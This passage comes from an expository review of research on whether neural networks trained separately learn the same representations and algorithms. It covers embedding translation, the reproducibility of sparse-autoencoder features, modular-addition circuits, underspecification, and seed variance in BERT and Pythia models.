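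The translator maps embeddings from both models into a common space and back out. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, while the translator learns to make them indistinguishable. The translator is also trained to recover the original embedding after translating it to the other model and back, and to preserve the similarities between texts. When the researchers removed individual parts of this training, the translator for one pair of models stopped finding the right match.

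They tested it on texts it had not seen, in batches of 8,192. For each translated embedding, they checked whether the closest genuine embedding belonged to the same text. Most of the models have between 109 and 278 million weights. Three of them, GTE, E5 and Stella, started from the same pretrained model, BERT, and their embeddings match 99% to 100% of the time with no translation at all. These pairs therefore say little about independent training. The pairs built on different base models are more informative:

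| Translation | Model sizes (million weights) | Cosine similarity | Correct text found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 278 to 110 | 0.80 | 99% |
| Stella to GTR | 109 to 110 | 0.82 | 100% |
| GTR to E5 | 110 to 109 | 0.83 | 84% |
| E5 to GTR | 109 to 110 | 0.74 | 82% |

Across all such pairs, the cosine similarity to the correct embedding ranged from 0.74 to 0.87, and the translator found the correct text 82% to 100% of the time. Without translation, the matches were no better than chance. The share of correct texts is better evidence than the cosine similarity. For GTR to E5, a simpler method that pairs up the two sets of embeddings also reached a similarity of 0.83 but found the correct text 0% of the time.

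Since the translator had no matching pairs to learn from, it could only succeed if the two sets of embeddings had a similar and fairly distinctive shape. Jha and colleagues' hypothesis covers only models with the same objective and the same kind of data, in this case text, so the weak agreement on distances between image and language models doesn't contradict it. Translation to and from CLIP, which also learned from images, was much worse, with accuracy between 0% and 72%. Translators trained on Wikipedia-based data did well on tweets, but on medical records many pairs found the correct text less than 15% of the time. Training was also unstable, so the team kept the best of several attempts. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) attempts the same kind of alignment with linear transformations, which have less freedom to create a match that isn't there.

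### Features and sparse autoencoders

The measures so far compare whole layers, and two layers can look similar overall while containing different features. Some features do recur across models. Huh and colleagues cite work by Dravid and colleagues on "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same patterns in a range of image models. But in language models a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so individual neurons are a poor unit for comparing these models.

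Sparse autoencoders are often used to try to separate these mixtures. A sparse autoencoder is a small network with one very wide hidden layer, trained to reproduce a language model's activations while using only a few of its hidden units at a time. Its encoder computes which units are active for a given list of activations, and its decoder rebuilds the list by adding up one fixed direction for each active unit. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a unit and treat the unit as a feature, such as "percent signs after numbers".

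If these features were the model's own building blocks, two autoencoders trained on the same model should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on Pythia 160M, a small language model, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 units each on the same activations in the same order, so that only the starting weights differed. They then paired units across the two autoencoders with the assignment algorithm that others use to match neurons. They counted a unit as shared if its encoder and decoder directions gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

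The two autoencoders shared only 42% of their units. The figure was 30% for autoencoders with about 131,000 units trained on Llama 3 8B. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the units in each had no counterpart in the other eight. Many unmatched units were still meaningful. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, though its closest partner in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10.

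Autoencoders shared fewer units when they were larger and more when they were trained longer. The design also mattered. Paulo and Belrose used one that keeps a fixed number of the most active units, but an older design that penalizes total activity was more stable. Earlier studies with smaller autoencoders of the older type found more than 90% of units shared on GPT-2. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that an autoencoder's functional behavior does not guarantee that its features are reproducible.

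This limits what feature overlap between two language models can show. Suppose 25% of the features in one model's autoencoder have a match in another model's. Two autoencoders trained on the same model might share only 30%, so the 25% has to be compared with that baseline. High overlap is ambiguous as well. A percent-sign feature is useful to any model trained on a lot of text, so finding one in two models is evidence more about the text than about how the models work.

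The result also bears on independent runs, because an autoencoder is a neural network. The two autoencoders in each pair were trained on the same data in the same order, yet more than half of their hidden units had no close match in the other. Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the many local optima of the autoencoder's loss, which are solutions that no small change improves.

### When equal outputs force similar representations

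Theory can say when two models must have similar representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) study the question in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* for a broad family of models that includes GPT-style language models and ordinary classifiers. Such a model turns an input x into a list of M numbers, f(x), and has another list of M numbers, g(y), for each possible answer y. The probability of answer y is

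p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / (the sum of exp(f(x) · g(y′)) over all answers y′)

Suppose a second model, with lists f′ and g′, gives exactly the same probabilities for every input and answer. The argument then takes three steps:

1. Pick one answer y₀ as a reference. The sum in the formula cancels when we compare two answers, so log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · [g(y) − g(y₀)]. The left side is the same for both models, so the right side must be too.
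2. Pick M other answers for which the differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent. This gives M equations for the M numbers in f(x).
3. Solve them. The result is f(x) = A f′(x), where A is a fixed matrix that doesn't depend on x.

The two representations are therefore equal up to a linear map. The second step needs what Nielsen and colleagues call diversity, which requires more possible answers than numbers in f(x) and enough variety among the inputs. GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible next tokens, and its f(x) has on the order of a thousand numbers, so it easily meets the condition. An image classifier with ten classes and 512 neurons in its last hidden layer doesn't meet it.

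Real models never have exactly equal outputs, and Nielsen and colleagues prove by construction that nearly equal outputs are not enough. A small example can illustrate their construction. A classifier places four classes at the corners of a square, in the order cat, dog, car, truck. Each input's f(x) is an arrow of length 1 toward its class, and each g(y) is an arrow of length 10 in the direction of class y. A picture of a cat gets a score of 10 for cat, 0 for the two neighboring classes and −10 for the opposite one, so cat has a probability of 99.99%. A second classifier works the same way but uses the order cat, car, dog, truck.

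Both classifiers are almost always right and almost perfectly confident. The KL divergence between them, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, is about 0.0005, and lengthening the g arrows brings it arbitrarily close to zero. But cats are next to dogs in the first classifier and opposite them in the second, and no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. This difference shows up only in the tiny probabilities of wrong answers, which hardly affect the KL divergence or the loss.

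Two models can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect score and still have dissimilar representations. Nielsen and colleagues also found this in practice when they trained classifiers on CIFAR-10. Some pairs performed similarly well but had quite different representations, apparently for the same reason. Huh and colleagues cite an earlier theoretical result that models with similar outputs have similar internal activations, but this can't hold for every measure of output similarity.

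Nielsen and colleagues define another distance between models, based on how the logarithms of the probabilities vary, which gives unlikely answers much more influence. They prove that models close by this distance have similar representations. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks ended up closer by this distance and had more similar representations. The theory doesn't show that training must bring models this close, so the experimental result is evidence of a tendency in wide networks, consistent with the CKA measurements.

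The theory covers only the last hidden layer, and the result about near-perfect scores assumes that each input has one correct answer. In text, many next words are usually plausible, and a language model loses accuracy if it divides the probability among them wrongly. Training therefore probably constrains a language model's last layer more than a classifier's, though very unlikely words still have little effect on the loss.

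## Algorithms learned on small tasks

Two networks with similar representations may still compute their answers differently. Researchers cannot yet work out a large network's whole computation from its weights. They have come close on a few small tasks, so there they can check whether independent runs learn the same algorithm.

### Modular addition

The most studied of these tasks is modular addition. Given two whole numbers a and b below n, the network must predict the remainder when a + b is divided by n. On a 12-hour clock, for example, n is 12 and 10 + 3 = 1. Researchers often use n = 59 or n = 113, train a small network on most of the n² possible pairs and test it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't show that 4 comes after 3.

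In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer does this. Pick a whole number k, called a frequency, and let w = 2πk/n. Then:

1. The network places each number on a circle, so that a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), and b likewise.
2. It combines the two points into the point at the summed angle, using identities such as cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

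With a single circle, a small error can change the answer, because for n = 59 and k = 1 the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbors score 0.994. Adding a second circle with k = 17 raises the correct score to 2, while the best wrong answer scores 1.73, because numbers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on the other. The networks that Nanda and colleagues studied used between three and eight frequencies.

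### Shared algorithm, different components

Modular addition is one example of a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two into a third. (The rule must also be associative, one element must change nothing, and every element must have an inverse.) The 120 ways of shuffling five objects form another group, in which combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a single algorithm for all such tasks:

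1. Replace each element with a square matrix, taken from a set of matrices that multiply in the same way as the elements combine.
2. Multiply the matrices for a and b, which gives the matrix for the answer.
3. For each candidate c, multiply the result by the matrix for c's inverse and add up the diagonal entries. The total is largest when c is the answer.

For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and each frequency gives a different set. For shuffles, the simplest set has two values, +1 for shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others. These values narrow down the answer but don't identify it, so a network also needs a set of larger matrices.

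Chughtai and colleagues trained two network designs on seven groups, with four seeds each, and found signs of this algorithm in all of them. But the matrix sets that the networks used varied with the seed. Across 50 runs on shuffles of five objects, most networks used two sets, typically the +1/−1 set and one of the two 4 × 4 sets. Others used more, and no network used the 6 × 6 set. Networks also learned the sets in different orders. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that the runs share a family of algorithms but the components each run uses depend on chance.

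For modular addition with a prime n, the choice of frequency matters about as little as the order of neurons. Multiplying every number by 3 keeps correct sums correct, since 3a + 3b = 3(a + b), and turns a circle of frequency 1 into a circle of frequency 3. The numbers are only arbitrary symbols to the network, so nothing in training favors either circle. When n = 59, there are 29 available frequencies. Two runs that each use five of them at random will share fewer than one on average, but may otherwise differ little.

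The matrix sets for shuffles are not interchangeable in this way, and networks learned one 4 × 4 set far more often than the other. This puzzled Chughtai and colleagues because the less common set performs better for a given total size of weights. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, suggest that networks learn the more common set more often because a complete circuit for it needs at least 25 neurons, compared with 100 for the other. Ranking all the sets by a measure of this kind reproduces how often networks learn them. A volume-weighted random draw might show the same pattern if circuits with fewer neurons take up more of the weight space, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

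### Disagreement about a single network

Researchers have also disagreed about what the algorithm is. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the shuffle experiments with the same design but concluded instead that each neuron detects whether the combined shuffle has a simple property, such as sending object 1 to position 5. The contributions from the two inputs cancel if and only if the shuffle has that property. Twenty-five properties of this kind are enough to identify any shuffle of five objects.

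Wu and colleagues found that both accounts were partly right. The matrices that a network uses also permute a small set of vectors, and this structure explains both teams' observations. To test their explanation, they wrote a program that uses it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. They ran the program on 100 almost perfectly accurate networks that differed only in their random starting weights. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but proved nothing for about half.

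Wu and colleagues inspected the networks for which the proof failed and found that many did depart from the explanation, so the failures were not all due to a crude proof method. Some networks lacked part of the structure, and some used inconsistent vectors. The inconsistent ones also had higher loss and larger weights, as if they had stopped at a worse solution. Independent runs on this task therefore share the general approach, but perhaps only half of them carry it out in the clean form.

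### Clock and pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported a larger difference on modular addition. The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found, which the paper calls the clock, has to multiply values that depend on a by values that depend on b. A transformer's attention can do this. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that it no longer depended on the input, the networks still learned the task, but with a different algorithm, which they call the pizza.

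The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30°, the midpoint of 0 and 1 lies in the direction of 15°. The midpoint of 10 and 3 also lies at 15°, though closer to the center, and that of 6 and 7 lies directly opposite, at 195°. Doubling any of these angles gives 30°, which is the correct answer, 1. Doubling needs only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, as in the two-unit network for |x|. The scores are

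- clock: cos w(a + b − c)
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm weak when a and b are nearly opposite each other. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 both fall at the center, although the sums are 8 and 10. A network has to make up for this with circles of other frequencies.

Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the attention they kept. Networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as attention increased, and wider networks switched at higher levels of attention. Many networks fit neither description. Among one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly, only 34% arranged the numbers in clean circles, and among those with two to four layers, 6% to 12% did. This criterion is strict and applies only to how the network first encodes the numbers, so some of the rest may still use similar computations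 later.

### One algorithm or two?

Two papers from 2025 argue that the clock and pizza algorithms are versions of the same thing. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare what networks do with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a large modular problem into smaller ones. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each frequency in a trained network also narrows down the answer, but to numbers near each other on that frequency's circle rather than numbers with the same remainder. Combining the frequencies leaves one answer.

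McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of random frequencies proportional to log n is enough to clearly separate the correct answer from the others. In trained clock, pizza and plain networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly like log n. This prediction matters because a sufficiently vague template would fit any two networks. The template still leaves a lot open, and the researchers acknowledge that different circuits can implement it. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned encoding of the inputs break the pattern by using all of the roughly n/2 frequencies, and the researchers don't know why.

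Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise naturally. They grouped the neurons in the first hidden layer by frequency and looked at how the input pairs were arranged in each group's signals. In both a clock network and a pizza network from Zhong and colleagues' collection, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the pairs formed the disc of midpoints that the pizza algorithm uses. Hundreds of newly trained networks of the two types were also almost indistinguishable by this measure.

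Another design receives a and b side by side instead of added together, and it arranged the pairs on a torus (the surface of a doughnut) in four dimensions. Flattening the torus in the right direction gives the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count all these networks as one family.

This is good evidence that the clock and pizza networks have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought, but their outputs still differ. Zhong and colleagues measured how little the correct answer's score depends on the gap between a and b, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their example pizza network scored 0.17 and their example clock network scored 0.85. When they kept only three circles in each network, the clock network still got every answer right, while the pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%.

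### How far recurrent networks differ

Addition modulo n has only n² possible inputs, so it can't show how networks behave outside the range they trained on. Recurrent networks can be tested outside that range because they process a sequence step by step, feeding their internal state back in, so a researcher can make the sequence longer. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) describes experiments on 3,400 such networks with four tasks, including remembering a value over a delay and tracking position from movements alone.

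They compared independent runs in three ways. For dynamics, they measured how similarly the internal states evolve over time. For weights, they measured the distance between networks after allowing for neuron order. For behavior, they measured how much the networks' responses vary on sequences twice as long as those in training. They then changed one factor at a time:

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behavior on longer sequences |
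|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Wider network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Pressure toward sparse or low-rank weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

In feature learning, training reshapes a network's internal features instead of relying on the random ones it started with. Networks trained with strong feature learning had similar internal dynamics on the training task but behaved differently from one another on longer sequences. Huang and Rajan suspect that this happened because the networks fit the training task too closely.

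The effect of harder tasks fits the contravariance principle, which holds that a harder task has fewer solutions and so leaves less room for them to differ. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a formal version, in which a linear map relates any two minimal solutions to a hard enough task in ReLU networks. Ordinary trained networks usually have more capacity than they need, so the result may not apply to them directly. However, the weights were further apart on harder tasks. Huang and Rajan suggest that solutions to harder tasks are more sparsely spread in weight space.

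Smaller studies also find a limited variety of solutions. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner (2021) sorted the solutions to each task into a handful of types that extrapolated differently, and traced these types back to the starting weights. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) reports at least five kinds of solution among about 90 networks, though the networks also differed in design. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), one group of neurons stayed largely separate from the others in every run, while the way the network switched between rhythms varied. The researchers think the task constrains some parts of the solution more than others.

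Ordinary training also misses some solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that trains networks one after another and penalizes each for activity that resembles its predecessors'. The resulting networks solved the same tasks but kept information in constantly changing patterns of activity instead of stable states, and some did better on difficult unfamiliar inputs. The programs that fit the data are therefore more varied than those independent runs usually reach, which is further evidence against the uniform version of the random-program picture.

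### Same features, different encodings

Runs can also differ in the path they take to a solution. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, does well on new ones. In steady learning, performance on training and new examples improves together. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) produced both paths with the same data and network design by changing only the scale of the starting weights.

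The two tasks were modular addition with n = 113 and telling ordered from disordered snapshots of the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. On modular addition, most neurons in both kinds of network specialized in a single frequency. On the snapshots, every neuron in the last hidden layer tracked the energy, which depends on how many neighboring magnets point in opposite directions. The second result is partly by design, because the researchers included snapshots that a network would misclassify if it relied on the other obvious feature, the overall direction of the magnets.

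The networks encoded these features with very different efficiency. On modular addition, some steadily trained networks still worked after losing far more of their weights than the grokked networks could. In the most extreme case, deleting 95% of the weights reduced accuracy by only about 5%, although by then the neurons' specialization in single frequencies was breaking down. The advantage disappeared with larger training batches, and the Ising task showed no clear pattern. A conference abstract on the same work, *Same features, different encodings*, adds MNIST handwritten digits as a third task with shared features.

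### What "the same program" can mean

In the loosest sense, two training runs converge if their networks compute the same function. On modular addition, all runs that reach perfect accuracy on every input pair converge in this sense. This is weak evidence that runs converge on tasks with no single correct answer, and researchers often analyze only the runs that succeed.

In a stricter sense, runs converge if their networks use the same family of algorithm. Independent runs on modular addition and group operations mostly do, though this depends on how abstractly one describes the algorithm. In the strictest sense, the networks must use the same components, such as the same frequencies or matrix sets, and runs regularly differ in these. Predicting a network's answers on ordinary inputs requires only the loosest kind of convergence, but reusing an explanation of one network to inspect or edit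 another requires the strictest kind, or at least a list of the possible components.

It is unclear how well these results carry over to large models. Large models have harder tasks and wider layers, both of which made the dynamics and behavior of separate runs more alike in the recurrent networks. But large models also learn many tasks at once, and nobody has a complete list of the algorithms that could solve them. Three teams, publishing over about 20 months, only partly explained networks with one hidden layer, so a similar comparison between two language models is a long way off, even where the models share many features. The small networks also don't pursue outcomes in the world, so their agreement is not direct evidence about goals.

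## How repeated runs behave on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers can train the same network design many times and compare the answers, even without knowing the algorithm each network uses. Runs that differ only in their random seed usually do about equally well on inputs like the training data, but they sometimes follow quite different rules on unfamiliar inputs.

### How much agreement accuracy alone produces

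Two accurate networks often agree simply because both are usually right. Suppose two classifiers are each 95% accurate on a task with two possible answers, and their errors are independent. They are both right on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of inputs and both wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. Since there is only one wrong answer, they agree in both cases, or on 90.5% of inputs. Even if their errors never overlapped, they would agree on 90%. Agreement of 91% is therefore hardly evidence that the two share errors, and it would have to be clearly above 90.5% to show that they do.

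When a task has more possible answers, two networks can be wrong in different ways. If each is right with probability a, there are k possible answers, and the wrong ones are equally likely, independent errors give an agreement of

a² + (1 − a)²/(k − 1)

This baseline falls quickly as accuracy drops. Two networks that are each 60% accurate on a four-choice test would agree on only about 41% of the questions.

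Agreement above the baseline can still have a dull explanation. A blurred or mislabeled photograph will probably mislead any network, whatever its internal computation.

### Ordinary test performance

An image classifier's overall accuracy barely depends on the seed. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained a 9-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with the same settings. The networks averaged 94.42% accuracy on the test set, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart, but most of this spread was chance, specific to those test images. When Jordan split the test set in half and picked the quarter of the networks that did best on one half, they beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other half. Jordan estimates that the standard deviation would be 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar images.

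Predictions on single images vary much more. About 36.2% of the networks classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Jordan calls this pattern independent errors, which refers to one network's results on two images. Two networks' errors on the same image are not independent, because an image that most runs get wrong is hard for both.

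Earlier work that Jordan cites found that two runs disagree on about as many test images as each gets wrong. At 94.4% accuracy, they disagree on about 5.6% of the images, compared with 10.8% if their errors were independent. The CIFAR-100 networks of Garipov and colleagues roughly fit this pattern, with about 20% disagreement compared with 43% if their errors were independent.

The match between error and disagreement follows from class-wise calibration, which means that if 70% of runs call each image in some group a cat, then about 70% of those images are cats. In a task with only cats and dogs, a single run is wrong on such images with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, by calling a dog a cat or a cat a dog. Two runs disagree with the same probability, because either one may say "cat" while the other says "dog". So on familiar inputs, the seed mostly affects the answers to images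 that are hard to classify.

Jordan found two cases in which overall accuracy varied more than usual between runs. One was fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) of BERT, an early Google language model. Over 1,000 runs on a paraphrase task, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 percentage points for the base version and 2.08 for the large one. The other was testing on an unfamiliar kind of input. Among 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the standard deviation was 0.034 points on the usual test images and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. That is still small, although any 50 runs would typically include a pair more than one point apart on the sketches. Jordan doesn't know why variance rises when the inputs change.

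### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) give a general account of how equally accurate models can behave differently. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. The standard held-out test can't distinguish these models, so which one the procedure returns is in effect arbitrary.

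Underspecification differs from a flaw in the data. In one study, a classifier for skin lesions relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks helped on the training data, so any well-trained network should use them, and repeated runs would share the fault. With underspecification, the training data favor neither the intended rule nor the shortcut, so repeated runs can have different faults.

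D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification by training models that differed only in arbitrary details such as the random seed, then running stress tests on specially chosen inputs. Some tests compare groups within the data, some use a different kind of data, and some alter single inputs to see whether the answer changes as it should. Variation between models on these tests is evidence of underspecification, whereas a drop in performance that all the models share would point to a flaw in the data. The researchers found such variation in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

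### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples.

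All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI test pairs. On average, two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of the pairs. With three possible answers and 84% accuracy, two copies whose errors were independent would agree on only about 72%, so the copies shared many errors. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs, and all 100 were wrong on 526.

The copies differed on HANS, a diagnostic set that exposes shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. It works well on MNLI but fails when, for example, the sentences are "the nurse called the pilot" and "the pilot called the nurse". On HANS pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, the copies scored between 5% and 55%, and random guessing would score 50%. The range was wide for most sentence types:

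| Type of sentence pair | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Extra relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive sentence | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The copies that scored 0% and 66% on swapped sentences must have disagreed on at least 66% of those pairs, even though their scores on the standard test were almost the same. All 100 copies failed on the passive sentences. Repeated runs therefore shared some wrong generalizations and differed on others.

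McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima and that training isn't biased toward any one of them, so small random differences determine which one a run reaches. They expect even more variation if pretraining were also repeated, since all the copies here took most of their starting weights from the same pretraining run.

Other tasks show similar splits. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) reports large differences in how well 15 models, trained from three sets of starting weights and five data orders, added numbers longer than those in training. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes pretrained image models fine-tuned to judge whether two shapes are the same, in runs that differed only in how examples were grouped into batches. In the two best setups, most of the five runs did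 well on all three unfamiliar sets of images, but one or two did much worse on all three. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) reports that transformers that learned to skip written-out reasoning steps could succeed on familiar problems but fail on unfamiliar ones.

### Barriers between different strategies

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a loss barrier separates fine-tuned copies of BERT that follow different rules. The copies were those that McCoy and colleagues had released. The barriers were measured using the loss on ordinary MNLI pairs, so this measurement involved no unfamiliar inputs.

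The copies that did best on HANS connected to each other with little barrier, as did those that did worst, but the loss rose between the two groups. The team defined the convexity gap as the highest barrier on any part of the straight line between two networks, and grouping all the copies so that networks with small gaps were together gave two basins. Networks in the larger basin tended to use shortcuts that depend on sentence structure, while those in the smaller one treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. A network's position relative to the two groups predicted its HANS score much better than the sharpness of its minimum did (how steeply the loss rises nearby).

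The same split appeared in copies of BERT trained to spot duplicate questions. As training went on, copies near the boundary sometimes drifted toward the group that generalized better, but those deep inside either group moved further in. This agrees with the finding that early training often determines which basin a network ends up in.

A difference in neuron order probably doesn't explain these barriers. When Juneja and colleagues applied the matching method of Ainsworth and colleagues, the best ordering it found left every neuron in place. That is plausible for networks that share pretrained weights, though the method could have missed a better ordering. The link between basin and behavior is a matter of degree. The two groups also differed somewhat on ordinary MNLI pairs. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, networks outside the main group were extremely rare.

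Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, deliberately trained networks to use different cues. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 images at a position that depended on the class. A ResNet-18 trained on these images used the box, and one trained on the plain images ignored it. The team counts two networks as mechanistically similar if they ignore the same changes to the input, such as moving the box or swapping the picture behind it.

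Lubana and colleagues found a curved path of low loss between two networks, but the loss rose along the straight line between them, even after activation matching. They conjecture that if two networks lack a straight low-loss path after allowing for reordering and similar symmetries, their mechanisms must differ. They proved this for a simplified network with one hidden layer.

They also showed how a network can stay in its basin and keep its bad habit. They trained networks on data in which 60% of the images had the box, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without it:

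| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning, small steps | Fine-tuning that forces a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.8% | 74.1% |
| Box in a random position | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| Box correct, picture random | 90.1% | 8.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network still followed the box when the box and the picture disagreed. The other method adds one loss term that pushes the network across a barrier from its old weights and another that makes its representations ignore the box. The resulting network used the picture, and its accuracy was close to chance when only the box was informative.

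This is weaker evidence about seeds than the BERT results, because Lubana and colleagues created the difference in mechanism through the training data. Their conjecture also runs in only one direction. Two networks with different mechanisms can have a flat line between them, as the earlier example of two networks trained only on x = 1 shows. Lubana and colleagues give the example of linear equations with several solutions, where every blend of two solutions is also a solution.

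The conjecture is also hard to apply to independent runs, because a barrier that remains after matching may only mean that the method missed the best ordering or another symmetry. Copies of one pretrained network mostly avoid this problem, so a barrier between them is better evidence of a real difference.

### Predicting a network's rule from its internals

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to tell valid strings of parentheses from invalid ones, with 15 runs for each combination of depth, number of attention heads and weight decay. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. One checks only that the string has as many opening as closing parentheses, and the other also checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The two rules disagree on strings such as ")(", which the training data never included.

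All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On 1,000 strings where the rules disagree, most networks fell into two groups, each close to one of the rules. A third, smaller group, made up of one-layer networks trained without weight decay, responded only to the first symbol. These networks did not use this crude rule on familiar strings, so testing on those strings would not have revealed it. The researchers suspect that the rule is left over from an early stage of training.

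Depth and weight decay had the most influence on which rule a network followed. None of the one-layer networks learned the nesting rule. Deeper networks could learn either rule, and the seed sometimes determined which one. Weight decay made runs with the same settings more consistent, but which rule it made more likely depended on depth.

Li and colleagues then tried to predict which rule each network would follow from its attention on familiar strings. Some heads attended mainly to the places where a string broke the nesting rule, or mainly to those where it didn't. Networks with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. Using the attention patterns gave better predictions than using the training settings alone. A similar method worked on 79 transformers that turned English statements into questions, a task where the training examples also fit two rules.

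An attention head that predicts which rule a network follows doesn't always help the network apply that rule. When the team forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, networks with one type of nesting-related head followed the nesting rule less often, but networks with a more common type followed it more often. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average. So researchers may be able to use a sign like this to predict a network's behavior before they understand how the network computes its rule. However, the team needed hundreds of networks to find the sign, and they already knew which rules to look for.

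*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal connections that produce each answer to predict how accurate image classifiers will be on an unfamiliar picture style. Its score is high if the connections behind a class stay the same across styles and differ from those behind other classes. Across 48 networks, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the unfamiliar style, compared with 0.58 for CKA. The networks differed in design and training objective, so the result doesn't show that the score could distinguish runs that differ only in random seed.

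### Pretraining language models repeatedly

The BERT copies shared their pretraining. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 language models that were each pretrained from scratch, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. The seed changed both the starting weights and the way the training text was split into batches.

Models of the same size trained from different seeds had very similar accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks. Small classifiers trained to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' activations detected it at about the same stage of training for every seed. The models also represented this information with similar efficiency.

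Individual answers agreed much less. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, settled at about 0.5. On a test with four equally common answers, that means two models choose the same answer on about 62.5% of the questions (0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75). Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for accuracy. If both models were 60% accurate and made independent errors, they would already agree on about 41% of the questions. Agreement of 62.5% would then mean that they share many errors, though they would still disagree on more than a third of the questions.

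Two of the ten largest models were outliers whose loss spiked and accuracy dropped suddenly during training. Van der Wal and colleagues could identify these two runs from statistics of the weights, even with a method fitted to smaller models, but they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to do so. Some measures of gender bias also varied widely, which they attribute mainly to unreliable tests.

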